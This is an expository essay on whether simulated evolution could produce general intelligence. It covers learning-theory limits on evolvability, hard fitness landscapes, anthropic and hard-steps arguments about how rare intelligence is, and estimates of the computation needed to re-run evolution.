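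For simulated evolution, the answer to this dispute depends on the task. Andrews and Salzberg, in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, extend MacKay's models to genetic algorithms, where a programmer can turn recombination on or off. Recombination brings a large gain if the parts of a solution contribute separately. If they work only in combination, the limit may be closer to one bit per generation. At that rate, half a billion bits, Adami and LaBar's upper limit for the functional part of human DNA, would take half a billion generations.

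### What a score leaves out

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which abilities selection can reach in a reasonable number of generations. He treated evolution as a restricted kind of learning. He modelled an organism as a function r that responds to each situation x with +1 or −1, and an ideal function f gives the best response. Fitness is the average of r(x)f(x) over the situations the organism meets, so it is 1 for an organism that is always right and 0 for one that is right half the time. Mutation proposes variants of r, and selection favours those with higher fitness. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if some scheme of mutation and selection gets close to every function in the class with resources that grow only polynomially with the problem's size, for example as its square or cube.

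In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that this definition is equivalent to one from learning theory. A class is evolvable if and only if it can be learned efficiently through correlational statistical queries, as *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains. A learner using these queries never sees individual cases. It can only propose a function and receive a slightly inaccurate measure of how well the function's output correlates with the right answers on average. Every evolvable class can be learned this way because a fitness score is itself a correlation of this kind. To prove the converse, Feldman constructed an evolutionary algorithm that simulates the queries. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to ideal functions that change gradually over time.

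Parity functions are the standard example of a class that cannot evolve in this model. A parity function computes whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions in an n-bit string is odd or even. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) cites the result that no efficient statistical-query algorithm learns parity, which implies that parity is not evolvable.

Suppose the secret positions are the first and second, and an organism uses the first, second and third. Its rule is almost right, but it gives the wrong answer whenever the third bit is 1. If all strings are equally common, it is wrong half the time, so its fitness is 0, the same as if it answered at random. Every other wrong set of positions also scores 0, so selection cannot favor sets that are closer to the right one, and for 100 bits there are 2^100 sets to try.

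A learner that sees the individual cases can solve the problem easily. Each string with its correct answer gives one equation about the secret positions, and slightly more than 100 random cases will normally determine all of them. Averaging the cases into a fitness score removes the information this method uses.

Humans can learn parity rules, although selection could hardly have found each rule separately. Valiant's model covers organisms with fixed responses. An organism that learns during its lifetime can use individual cases, so selection might arrive at parity indirectly by first producing a general learner. The theorem does not settle whether selection can produce such a learner.

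### Waiting on a plateau

Unlike parity, which has only one right answer, a biological function may have a huge number. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) therefore studied broad targets in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*. They considered sequences of L letters from a four-letter alphabet like DNA's. A sequence succeeds if it differs from an ideal one in at most a fraction c of its positions, and all other sequences are equally fit. A population changes by one mutation at a time and drifts until it reaches the target.

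The critical value of c is 3/4. A random sequence matches the ideal in a quarter of its positions and differs in the other three quarters. Closer to the ideal than this, most mutations that change the distance spoil a correct letter, so drift carries the population away again. The average wait is polynomial in L if the target extends at least as far as this balance point, and exponential if it does not. *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”*, the paper's supplement, has these figures for the average number of generations:

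| Fraction of letters that may be wrong | 100 letters | 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 5.9 × 10^170 |
| 1/2 | 7.4 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^65 |
| 3/4 | 183 | 2,666 |

An average bacterial gene has about 1,000 letters, and bacteria have had at most about 10^14 generations. Even if 10^24 independent populations each searched for that long, and half the letters could be wrong, their chance of success would be below 10^−26. Recombination shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the gene's length, which is negligible because search time grows exponentially with that length.

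These waits depend on the plateau. *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length* (Pavlogiannis, 2014) also analyzes a slope on which each correct letter multiplies fitness by r in a population of N. The wait there is exponential only if c(1 + r^(N−1)/3) is less than 1. With no selection, r is 1 and the threshold is 3/4, as before. If each correct letter raises fitness by 1% in a population of 1,000, the threshold falls to about one wrong letter in 7,000.

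Chatterjee and colleagues also found a way to avoid the exponential wait without a fitness slope. Suppose gene duplication, or some other process, keeps producing new sequences only k mutations from the target. Each mutation moves a sequence closer to the target with probability at least 1/(4L), so each new sequence reaches the target within k mutations with probability at least 1/(4L)^k. For L = 1,000 and k = 2, this is one in 16 million. After L(4L)^k attempts, here 16 billion, the chance that all have failed is at most e^−L.

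This regeneration process needs a starting point near the target and repeated returns to it. A single population that starts two mutations away still takes exponentially long on average, because it will probably drift away. A programmer can imitate regeneration by storing useful programs and restarting from copies of them, provided that a stored program is already close to the next ability. Researchers have used Avida to test whether rewarding simpler abilities can supply such starting points.

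### Uphill all the way, and still too far

A population can also fail on a landscape where improvements are always available. Biologists traditionally assumed that selection quickly carries a population to a local peak, where no single mutation raises fitness, even if higher peaks lie elsewhere. In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, Kaznatcheev (2019) calls landscapes where this holds "easy" and argues that on "hard" ones a population cannot reach even a local peak in a reasonable time.

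The difficulty comes from epistasis, where the effect of one gene depends on others. In the NK model, a standard family of landscapes, each gene's contribution to fitness depends on K other genes. With K = 0, the genes' effects add up. Kaznatcheev showed in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) that with K = 2, there are landscapes on which every uphill path from some starting points is exponentially long. He also showed that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no evolutionary process can reach a local peak in polynomial time on all such landscapes.

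A single peak does not guarantee a quick climb either. The same 2013 paper describes single-peaked landscapes with n genes, where a path of fewer than n steps leads from every genotype to the peak. But a population that takes whichever beneficial mutation happens to spread needs, on average, a number of steps that grows exponentially with the cube root of n. Each step improves fitness, but the fitness of neighbouring genotypes does not indicate which step is on the short path.

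More recently, researchers have studied which patterns of interaction between genes make a landscape hard. They draw a graph with a dot for each gene and a line between any two genes that affect each other's contribution. In *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, Kaznatcheev and colleagues proved that if each of n genes has two variants and the graph is a tree, with no closed loops, the number of uphill steps is at most of order n². Slightly more tangled graphs can allow exponentially long climbs, although shorter ones may exist. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) presents landscapes on which every ascent is exponentially long, even though the graph is close to a simple chain. In *When Is Local Search Both Effective and Efficient?*, Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez identify a large class of single-peaked landscapes, which they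 call conditionally smooth, where many forms of local search are efficient.

Evolution need not reach a fitness peak to produce intelligence, and human beings are presumably not at one. Kaznatcheev argues that hard landscapes make open-ended evolution possible even when the number of genotypes is finite, because the population never runs out of improvements. But given these results, we can't infer that a simulation will reach a given level of ability soon just because the path there is uphill. Kaznatcheev offers candidates for hard landscapes in nature, from single genes to organisms with costly learning, but leaves open how common they are.

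### The unmapped landscape

All of these theorems start from a specified landscape, and nobody knows the shape of the landscape for general intelligence. It might have a steady slope, long plateaus, slopes that take exponentially long to climb, or all three in different regions. Biologists have a similar problem with much simpler traits. Neyfakh, Baranova and Mizrokhi (2006), in *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms*, wrote that evolutionary theory rested mostly on postulated landscapes because little was known about the real ones for complex functions. Six years later, *Exploring the Complexity of the HIV-1 Fitness Landscape* still described a near-complete lack of large, biologically realistic examples.

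Human evolution shows that at least one fitness landscape had a passable route to intelligence, but not how many other routes there were or how much luck it took to find that one. A simulation would have its own landscape, which depends on its programming language, its mutations and the tasks it rewards, so even a complete map of the natural landscape would not show whether the simulated one had a route.

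## What the natural record shows about how hard intelligence is to evolve

Human evolution is the only search known to have produced general intelligence. Since the 1970s, some researchers have argued from this one case that people should be able to build intelligent machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and he thought evolved intelligence should give engineers the same confidence.

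### The argument from evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduces the argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce it artificially before long.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries, unless a disaster or a decision not to try gets in the way. His reason for the second premise is that people can plan, so they should be able to reach the same result much faster than evolution, which works without forethought.

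Chalmers also lists ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have had supernatural help, or needed a history too complex to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. He answers by adding to both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise more plausible, but it leaves the question of luck open, because someone who suspects extraordinary luck can now reject the first premise instead.

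*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) deals with luck in a separate premise, which states that if evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. The paper distinguishes two arguments that build on this premise. The argument from problem difficulty adds that a task that was non-hard for evolution cannot be extremely difficult for engineers, who will therefore probably manage it before long. The argument from evolutionary algorithms adds that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant amount of selection. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that computers would be fast enough even after another century of hardware progress.

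The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution's success at a problem as an upper bound on how hard that problem is for engineers. In slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman points out that people have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are relatively hard for evolution. If planning usually beats mutation, a problem that evolution solved should be well within engineers' reach. But Shulman and Bostrom note that this confidence in engineers needs independent support. Enough support would make the argument unnecessary, because such engineers could solve even problems that evolution could not.

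Both versions fail if intelligence was extremely hard to evolve. That may be the case even though it evolved on the one planet where anyone has looked.

### A success that every observer sees

Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

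In both scenarios, everyone who asks how their own species evolved lives on a planet where intelligence did evolve, because the other planets have no one there to ask the question. The resulting bias in what observers see is called an observation selection effect.

Shulman's slides compare intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins both navigate by echoes, so sonar seems not to be absurdly hard to evolve. If it were, people would probably live on a planet without it. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because people could only find themselves on a planet with intelligent life, however hard it is to evolve.

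Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. But intelligence exists on all planets with observers, whether it evolves easily or rarely, so finding it on Earth doesn't show how hard it is to evolve.

### Two ways of counting observers

This calculation treats Earth as a random draw from the planets that have observers, and philosophers disagree about whether it should. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. You know all this and discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

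Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were drawn at random from all the observers in some reference class, which here is everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You are 100 times as likely to be in one of the first ten rooms after heads as after tails, because everyone is in those rooms after heads and only 1% of people are in them after tails. Learning that you are in one of them therefore raises the probability of heads to 100/101.

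Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Your room number then favours heads by the same factor, leaving the two equally likely.

| Assumption | Probability of heads before learning the room | After learning it is one of the first ten |
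|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Self-Sampling with Self-Indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, the Self-Sampling Assumption does not change the relative probability of the two scenarios, because in both of them every such being comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours Non-hard Intelligence. That scenario would produce about 10^1000 times as many observers like us, so it becomes about 10^1000 times as likely relative to Hard Intelligence. Even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still be about 10^976 to one against it.

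The Self-Indication Assumption favours easier evolution only up to a point. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed and have seen no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, fewer civilisations would arrive as late as ours, and an earlier one might have colonised Earth before humans could evolve. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the assumption allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not something like 10^1000 times rarer.

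That would be enough to save the premise, but the assumption has problems. It requires anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us to become certain that such a world exists. Its conclusion about evolution also barely depends on biology, since almost any fossil record would have led to the same answer. To settle the question from the natural record, we have to use the Self-Sampling Assumption and look for evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee.

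### Intelligence outside the human line

Observers will always find that their own ancestors became intelligent, however hard intelligence is to evolve. Clever animals on other branches of the family tree are better evidence of that difficulty, because observers could exist without them. Biologists call the independent evolution of similar traits convergence.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, and its descendants also include nematodes and earthworms. Octopuses nevertheless evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, along with memory, visual communication and tool use.

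Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, are another case. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and some deceive thieves to protect their food stores. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and pass the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise its own reflection.

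These cases rule out many ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve. If learning, memory or tool use had needed a one-in-a-trillion accident, it should not have evolved again in a mollusc. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparative study by Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke that found no higher human ability without some precursor in other animals.

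Still, a crow's clever behavior may come from a brain design that cannot be extended much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare this possibility to chess programs, which beat people at chess using methods that are hard to adapt to other tasks. The more likely it is that octopus or crow intelligence is similarly limited, the less we can learn from its evolution about how hard human intelligence is to evolve.

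The separate lines also inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have been very hard to evolve. That ancestor may also have had some less obvious feature that made large brains possible, and that feature may have been extraordinarily unlikely to evolve. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved many times but all use proteins called opsins and rely on some of the same regulatory genes, such as PAX6, to develop. The animals' common ancestor already had both.

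Shulman's slides leave three possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, at least from a flatworm-like ancestor. The ancestral nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend, which would mean the luck came early in evolution. Or a hard step may separate octopuses, crows and chimpanzees from humans.

No other living species has reached the human level, which seems to favour the last possibility, but humans may have prevented a second case by occupying the niche first. Mills and colleagues mention Neanderthals, whom modern humans may have driven to extinction, as a possible second species with human-like intelligence. But Neanderthals were such close relatives of ours that they would hardly count as an independent success.

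An improbable step early in evolution would be less of an obstacle for a simulation than for life on a planet, because a simulation can start with artificial neurons and needn't evolve cells or bodies. This shortcut would fail if early neurons had some essential property that artificial ones lack, but Shulman and Bostrom note that models of single neurons already predict their behaviour well. A hard step between crows and humans would be a bigger obstacle, because a simulation would still have to get past it.

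### Carter's clock

The date of human origins provides separate evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared three lengths of time: how long intelligence took to evolve on Earth, how long Earth can support life, and how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if conditions stayed suitable indefinitely. The first two are similar. The third is unknown, but Carter saw no reason to expect it to be close to the others, because it depends on biology and the Sun's lifetime depends on physics.

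If the average time intelligence takes to evolve were much shorter than Earth's habitable period, intelligence should have appeared early. An average close to the habitable period would be a coincidence. If the average is far longer, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do must produce it before they stop being habitable, which may well mean late in their habitable periods. Carter concluded that the average is probably far longer than the habitable period and that intelligent life is therefore rare.

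He attributed the rarity to a small number of hard steps, necessary events whose expected waiting time is long compared with the time available. Suppose that a step has an expected wait τ and that a planet has a much shorter time t. The chance that the step happens in time is then about t/τ. For n steps that must happen in order, it is about

t^n / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ).

Let T be the whole habitable period and n the number of hard steps. If we take the chance of finishing all the steps by time t and divide it by the chance of finishing by time T, the expected waits for the steps cancel. Among planets that finish within T, a share of (t/T)^n should therefore have finished by time t, however hard the individual steps were. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) gives the average date of step m as mT/(n + 1), so the steps tend to be evenly spaced, with a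 gap of similar length between the last step and the end of the habitable period.

The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and you hear only about successes. In one successful run the times, from shortest to longest, were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but the other three took similar times. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would average only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in successful runs. A very hard lock is about equally likely to open at any moment in the hour, so making it harder reduces the number of successful runs but hardly changes how long the lock takes in them.

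The time left over limits the number of hard steps. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion years, which makes T about 5.6 billion:

| Hard steps | Average date of the last step (billion years) | Share of successful planets that finish by 4.5 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 52% |
| 7 | 4.9 | 22% |
| 20 | 5.3 | 1% |
| 100 | 5.5 | 3 in 10 billion |

Hanson's own figure for seven steps is 21%, so seven is a soft limit, but a hundred steps are practically impossible under this model. Carter allowed only one or two steps because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burns steadily, about 10 billion years in all. Later estimates of the habitable period are much shorter, which allows more steps, and *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) updates the count accordingly.

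Intelligence could have been very unlikely to evolve even if it required only a few hard steps. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) combined the dates of major transitions with deliberately uninformative starting assumptions. They found that the expected waits probably exceed Earth's lifetime, "perhaps by many orders of magnitude". The lock example suggests caution about how far they exceed it, because dates can rule out short waits but can hardly distinguish a hundred billion years from a trillion trillion. Estimates of very long waits therefore depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

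The model is more informative about recent evolution. Hard steps should usually be hundreds of millions of years apart, and the human and chimpanzee lines separated only about 6 million years ago, so Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred since then. That step could be human intelligence. Watson counts it as a hard step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years.

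One kind of luck would not show up in these dates. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear takes over every niche, and very few designs can be extended to human-level intelligence. Most planets would then never produce it, while the lucky ones would develop it on an ordinary schedule. Shulman and Bostrom concede that the hard-steps model cannot detect this.

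### Whether any step was hard

Mills and colleagues, who include Earth scientists, dispute Carter's reason for introducing hard steps. Carter found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed an easy process for billions of years, but they suggest several possible causes, above all the slow accumulation of oxygen.

They estimate from the highest settlements that people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live in a place permanently. The atmosphere has reliably held that much oxygen for only about 400 million years, roughly the last 9% of Earth's history. Open fires need more, about 88% of today's level. On this account, humans arrived soon after the planet became habitable for them, so Carter's comparison with the whole age of Earth is misleading.

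The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), animal multicellularity, and *Homo sapiens*. They look like hard steps in some respects. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and each appears to have happened only once, though an event can look unique without being improbable.

Other lines may have taken the same step and died out. Plants and algae carry out photosynthesis in structures that descend from bacteria, which an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures from different bacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago, though biologists long treated the earlier event as unique. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had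 lived a billion years ago and died out, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

Alternatively, the first success may prevent a second. The first organisms to release oxygen could have outcompeted any later rivals that had not yet perfected the chemistry. Their oxygen also destroyed the conditions in which life had begun, so life could not have started again in the same way.

These explanations are plausible, but most are untested for the steps that matter. Nobody has found remains of a second origin of life or a second line of complex cells. Oxygen cannot explain the dates of the two earliest candidates for hard steps, and researchers still disagree about whether low oxygen delayed the first animals. The oxygen came from photosynthesis, so if photosynthesis was unlikely to evolve, the delay began with a hard step. Mills and colleagues say they have proposed a testable alternative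 to the hard-steps model, not falsified it.

Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays and adds them to the calculation. If delays totaling D follow the earlier steps, and no further step is possible during them, the average date of the last step becomes (nT + D)/(n + 1), where n is the number of hard steps and T is the total time available. He takes T as 5.7 billion years and puts human origins 80% of the way through it. The best fit is four hard steps without delays, and between two and three with 1.5 billion years of delays.

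One of these hard steps is the emergence of humans. Watson's preferred candidates for the others are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and complex cells. He rejects multicellularity because complex forms of it evolved several times, and he is not convinced that the origin of life was unlikely. He also grants that the view that no step was hard is defensible. If that view is right, many other planets with life should eventually have oxygen in their atmospheres, whereas Watson expects that almost none of them will.

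The alternative helps the argument from evolution because it removes Carter's reason for thinking that intelligence is rare. It would also make Earth's long history less relevant to a simulation, since a programmer doesn't need to wait for an atmosphere to fill with oxygen. Watson's account is less favourable to the argument because one of his remaining steps is the one from other animals to humans.

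### What luck would add to the computation

If human evolution needed extraordinary luck, a simulation would need more computation than nervous systems performed on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom warn that reliable success might require simulating evolution on vast numbers of planets. If intelligence evolves on one planet in N, simulating N planets would take N times as much computation as simulating one.

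Running one world for longer can be much cheaper, and a simulated world has no ageing Sun to stop it. In the hard-steps model, the chance of success grows as t^n while it is small. With ten steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 1,024. Raising a small chance p to something near certainty therefore takes roughly p^(−1/n) times as long, whereas running more planets would cost 1/p times as much. Suppose, for illustration, that one planet in 10^20 succeeds:

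| Hard steps of equal difficulty | Factor by which the run must be longer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 |
| 2 | 10^10 |
| 3 | about 5 million |
| 10 | 100 |

The selection effect adds six or seven orders of magnitude to the computation if there were three hard steps, which is close to Watson's estimate, but only two orders of magnitude if there were ten. It adds less when there are more hard steps because the same overall improbability is spread over more of them.

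This result depends on the steps being about equally hard, which we cannot confirm from the dates. If two of the three had expected waits of only twice Earth's habitable period, the third would account for almost all the improbability, and the run would have to be more than 10^18 times as long. The success rate of one in 10^20 is also an assumption. At the rate in Hard Intelligence, one in 10^1000, even ten equal steps would require a run 10^100 times as long.

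The formula also assumes that each step has the same chance of happening in every period until it occurs. That assumption fails if a simulated world reaches a dead end, where more time would not help and the programmer would have to restart it. On the other hand, the correction should count only the improbable events that a simulation has to repeat. If the improbable events were photosynthesis and complex cells, a simulation that starts with artificial neurons can skip them, and its correction may be close to zero.

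### Evidence from a single success

Human evolution shows that variation and selection can, in principle, produce general intelligence under ordinary physical laws. This would be true even if it had happened only on Earth.

We can't estimate how often evolution produces human-level intelligence from our own case, because we can't count the times it failed. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people would be equally likely to find that they had evolved whether the success rate was one in two or one in 10^1000. Octopuses and crows evolved their intelligence separately from humans, which makes it less likely that the difficulty lay between the first nervous systems and fairly clever animals. We have no comparable evidence about how hard it was for nervous systems to originate or for fairly clever animals to reach human ability.

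Computer experiments avoid this particular bias because the researchers exist whether or not their simulated creatures become intelligent. They can run many worlds and, if they publish the failures as well as the successes, measure how often evolution reaches a given ability, at least in those worlds.

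## How much computation it would take to re-run evolution

An experimenter who wanted to know how often evolution produces intelligence would first need enough computation for one full run. Researchers measure this computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer) or FLOP/s (the number of such operations per second). The two best-known estimates count only the activity of neurons, so they leave out everything evolution did before nervous systems existed. Even so, both are far beyond any existing computer.

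### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals because scoring is usually the step in an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation. Scoring a creature for intelligence would plausibly require simulating how its brain develops, learns and thinks.

The estimate starts with insects, of which about 10^19 are alive at any time. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. Multiplying this by ten to allow for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles and mammals gives 10^25. This figure is deliberately generous, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, or fewer than 10^18 neurons in all.

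The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. The simplest single-neuron models take about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as that, while models that treat groups of neurons as a unit need a hundredth to a thousandth as much as the simplest single-neuron models. Shulman and Bostrom then simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, which multiplies the required speed by 10^9.

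| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that re-running evolution would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be 10^34. They seem to have divided by 1,000 to account for the most abstract models without first multiplying by the 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron that this reduction applies to. At 10^31 FLOP/s, each neuron would get one operation every 17 minutes.

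The correction supports the paper's claim that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, reached 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds 15 orders of magnitude, for a total of 10^31 FLOP/s. That would just reach the lower end of the printed range, but it falls short of the corrected figure by a factor of 1,000.

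There is also a limit to how much more hardware can shorten the run. Extra machines can simulate more creatures side by side, but a generation has to live before its offspring can. A billion years contains about 3 × 10^19 milliseconds. If a neuron model advances one millisecond at a time and a computer finishes each step in a nanosecond, which is only a few clock cycles on a modern processor, the run takes about 1,000 years. A one-year run would therefore need coarser time steps or much shorter lives.

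### Counting worms

The other estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which predicts when developers will be able to afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimates the computation required using several biological reference points, which she calls anchors. The evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved.

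Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, reproduces the calculation, which has three factors:

- Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10^16.
- The typical ancestor was tiny, so she uses nematodes, a group of small worms. Estimates of the number alive at any time run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she takes 10^21.
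- She assumes that a nematode's nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP/s.

The product is 10^41 FLOP. Using worms as the average makes little difference. Today's seven billion humans, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s in total, slightly less than the worms' 10^25 FLOP/s, and humans did not exist for most of the period.

Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give a total of 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP, so Cotra's figure is just below their range. Most of the spread in that range comes from how detailed the neuron models are. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's estimate works out to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, which is closer to the abstract models than to the simple single-neuron ones. The near-agreement at the low end is weak confirmation, because both calculations multiply a rough count of very small animals by a guess about how much detail a neuron simulation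 needs.

Cotra herself gives the evolution anchor little weight. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, lists her anchors with their median estimates:

| Anchor | What it measures | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network with the brain's processing power, if it takes up to about 17 minutes of experience to see whether a change helped | 10^32 | 15% |
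| Genome | The same, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Up to about 12 days of experience | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Up to about 32 years of experience | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these are much too low.

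### Attempts to correct the total

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects criticisms of the 10^41 figure and works out how much each would change it. Sempere objects that the calculation counts the computation needed to simulate brains but not their environment. The blogger Meandering Moose proposes simulating living things molecule by molecule. Ege Erdil starts from the energy Earth receives, and Ahuja and Schmidt modify this approach.

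| Proposal | FLOP | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Environment like the game Minecraft | adds 5 × 10^27 | One desktop computer, running for a billion years, supplies the world for every creature |
| Environment like a weather model | adds at least 4 × 10^29 | A global atmospheric simulation has enough detail |
| Erdil's energy bound | 10^45 | Evolution could not have computed more than Earth's energy allowed, after rough deductions for waste |
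| Ahuja and Schmidt, whole body | 2 × 10^40 | All of Earth's energy produces computation as efficiently as a human body |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain only | 6 × 10^40 | The same, at the efficiency of a human brain |
| Molecular simulation | 10^60 | Each atom costs one FLOP per simulated second |

The last row multiplies 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, by a million to cover other life and the environment, and by 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of a million arbitrary and think that one FLOP per atom is far too little, since atoms interact and the computation needed grows faster than their number. So 10^60 is too low for a real molecular simulation. But it's hard to see why anyone would need one, unless intelligence depends on the position of every atom in animals such as worms.

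Erdil's method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The minimum is proportional to temperature, and at 3 degrees above absolute zero it is about 3 × 10^−23 joules. Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough for 10^47 erasures. Erdil then makes four deductions:

- two or three orders of magnitude, because each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures;
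- four or five, because real physical systems work far above the minimum;
- two or three, because most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution;
- two, because Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, not 3.

Together these reduce the estimate by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, to between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settles on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

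Ahuja and Schmidt replace Landauer's minimum with the energy efficiency of people, dividing the energy a person eats, or a brain uses, by the computation the brain performs. They reason that an average joule of sunlight must produce less computation than a joule inside a person, because much sunlight bounces off clouds or warms the air. Their result of 2 × 10^40 should therefore be an upper bound, and it would be tighter than Cotra's estimate.

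However, both of Ahuja and Schmidt's figures seem to be a billion times too low, because their model appears to count one year of sunlight instead of a billion. They also ran the model with Landauer's minimum and got an upper bound of 6.19 × 10^46 operations. At 3 × 10^−23 joules each, these would use 2 × 10^24 joules, about half of Earth's energy for one year. Multiplying both figures by a billion gives bounds of 2 × 10^49 and 6 × 10^49.

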